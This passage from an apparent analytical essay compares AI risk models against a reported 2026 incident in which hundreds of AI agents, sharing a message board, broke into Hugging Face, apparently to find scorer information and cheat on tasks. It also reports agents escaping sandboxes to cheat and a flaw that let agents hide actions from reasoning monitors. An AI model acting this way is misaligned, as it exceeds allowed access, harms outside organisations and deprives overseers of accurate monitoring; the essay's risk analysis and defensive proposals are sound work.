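| ASI-PATH (2017) | Unanticipated escape routes; harmful pursuit of simple goals | Harm by cooperating agents short of superintelligence; defence by outsiders |
| MTAIR (2021–22) | Influence-seeking; coalitions; AI that helps with safety research | Harm before HLMI; recovery and relapse |
| Control loops (2025) | Outdated beliefs and slow reactions among staff | Detailed analysis of interacting agents |
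| Bow-tie preprint (June 2026) | A warning about linked barriers | Shared causes in its calculation |
| AI Safety Camp model (June 2026) | The value of transparency and fast responses | Warnings lost inside a company; pauses by the company itself, in its core loops |
| Gradual disempowerment (2025) | Not tested by the attack | Not tested by the attack |

The entries in the third column can look worse than they are, because anyone can add a missing box after the event. Hindsight is less of a problem for two of them, because MTAIR's team listed recovery among its model's limitations five years before the attack, and Barrett and Baum said in 2017 that they had not modelled outside containment as an intervention. The omission of cooperating agents is easier to excuse. Few people in 2017 would have had a good reason to draw hundreds of agents sharing a message board, and a map that included every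 such possibility would have been unreadable.

The second column may overstate how well the maps matched later events. MTAIR has so many boxes that some would match almost any incident. A match counts in a map's favor only if the map ruled out other outcomes. The camp's claim that governments respond slowly barely meets that standard, since most people would have said the same without a model. Mapmakers could make the test harder by publishing dated forecasts, such as a forecast of how many days will pass between the first internal warning and the end of the run in the next reported incident.

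One attack at one company is also a small sample, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

Reported incidents are not a representative sample of AI's effects either. A break-in leaves logs and a victim who may complain, but if officials slowly stopped making their own decisions, there might be no incident to report. Comparing maps with incidents therefore favours maps that show sudden losses of control, and the blank row for gradual disempowerment is not evidence against it.

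### Omissions that would change a decision

Some gaps matter less than they seem. A security team needs to keep the agents out of Hugging Face whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about the scorer. The exact number of agents also matters little, because once several hundred share what they find, another hundred would not change the choice of safeguards.

For an AI laboratory, the most important thing the maps left out is the difference between a single agent and a group. A laboratory working from ASI-PATH might test whether each AI can escape from its sandbox. After July, it should also test whether many agents can escape together, and check whether several barriers depend on the same service. Removing a shared service might reduce the risk more than adding another barrier that relies on it. Fixing or deleting impossible tasks, and giving agents an acceptable way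 to stop, would probably take less effort than either.

The missing step between staff and leaders suggests a rule that applies before an incident is complete. Regulators could require a company to send certain warnings to a named person with the authority to stop a run, and to record the reasons if the run continues. This rule would have applied on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. It might not have prevented the attack, because the named person could also have decided to continue.

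Recovery matters most to people outside the laboratories. A funder who relied on MTAIR might spend their whole budget on preventing loss of control. Hugging Face's experience is a reason to spend some of it on preparing likely victims, for example by giving them a capable AI model they can run themselves when commercial models refuse to help. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so many organisations may need such preparation.

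OpenAI's plans could create another shared weakness. The company is spending much more on AI systems that monitor its agents' written reasoning. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. If several safeguards come to depend on the same monitoring, drawing them as separate barriers on a map will repeat the mistake that the package service exposed.
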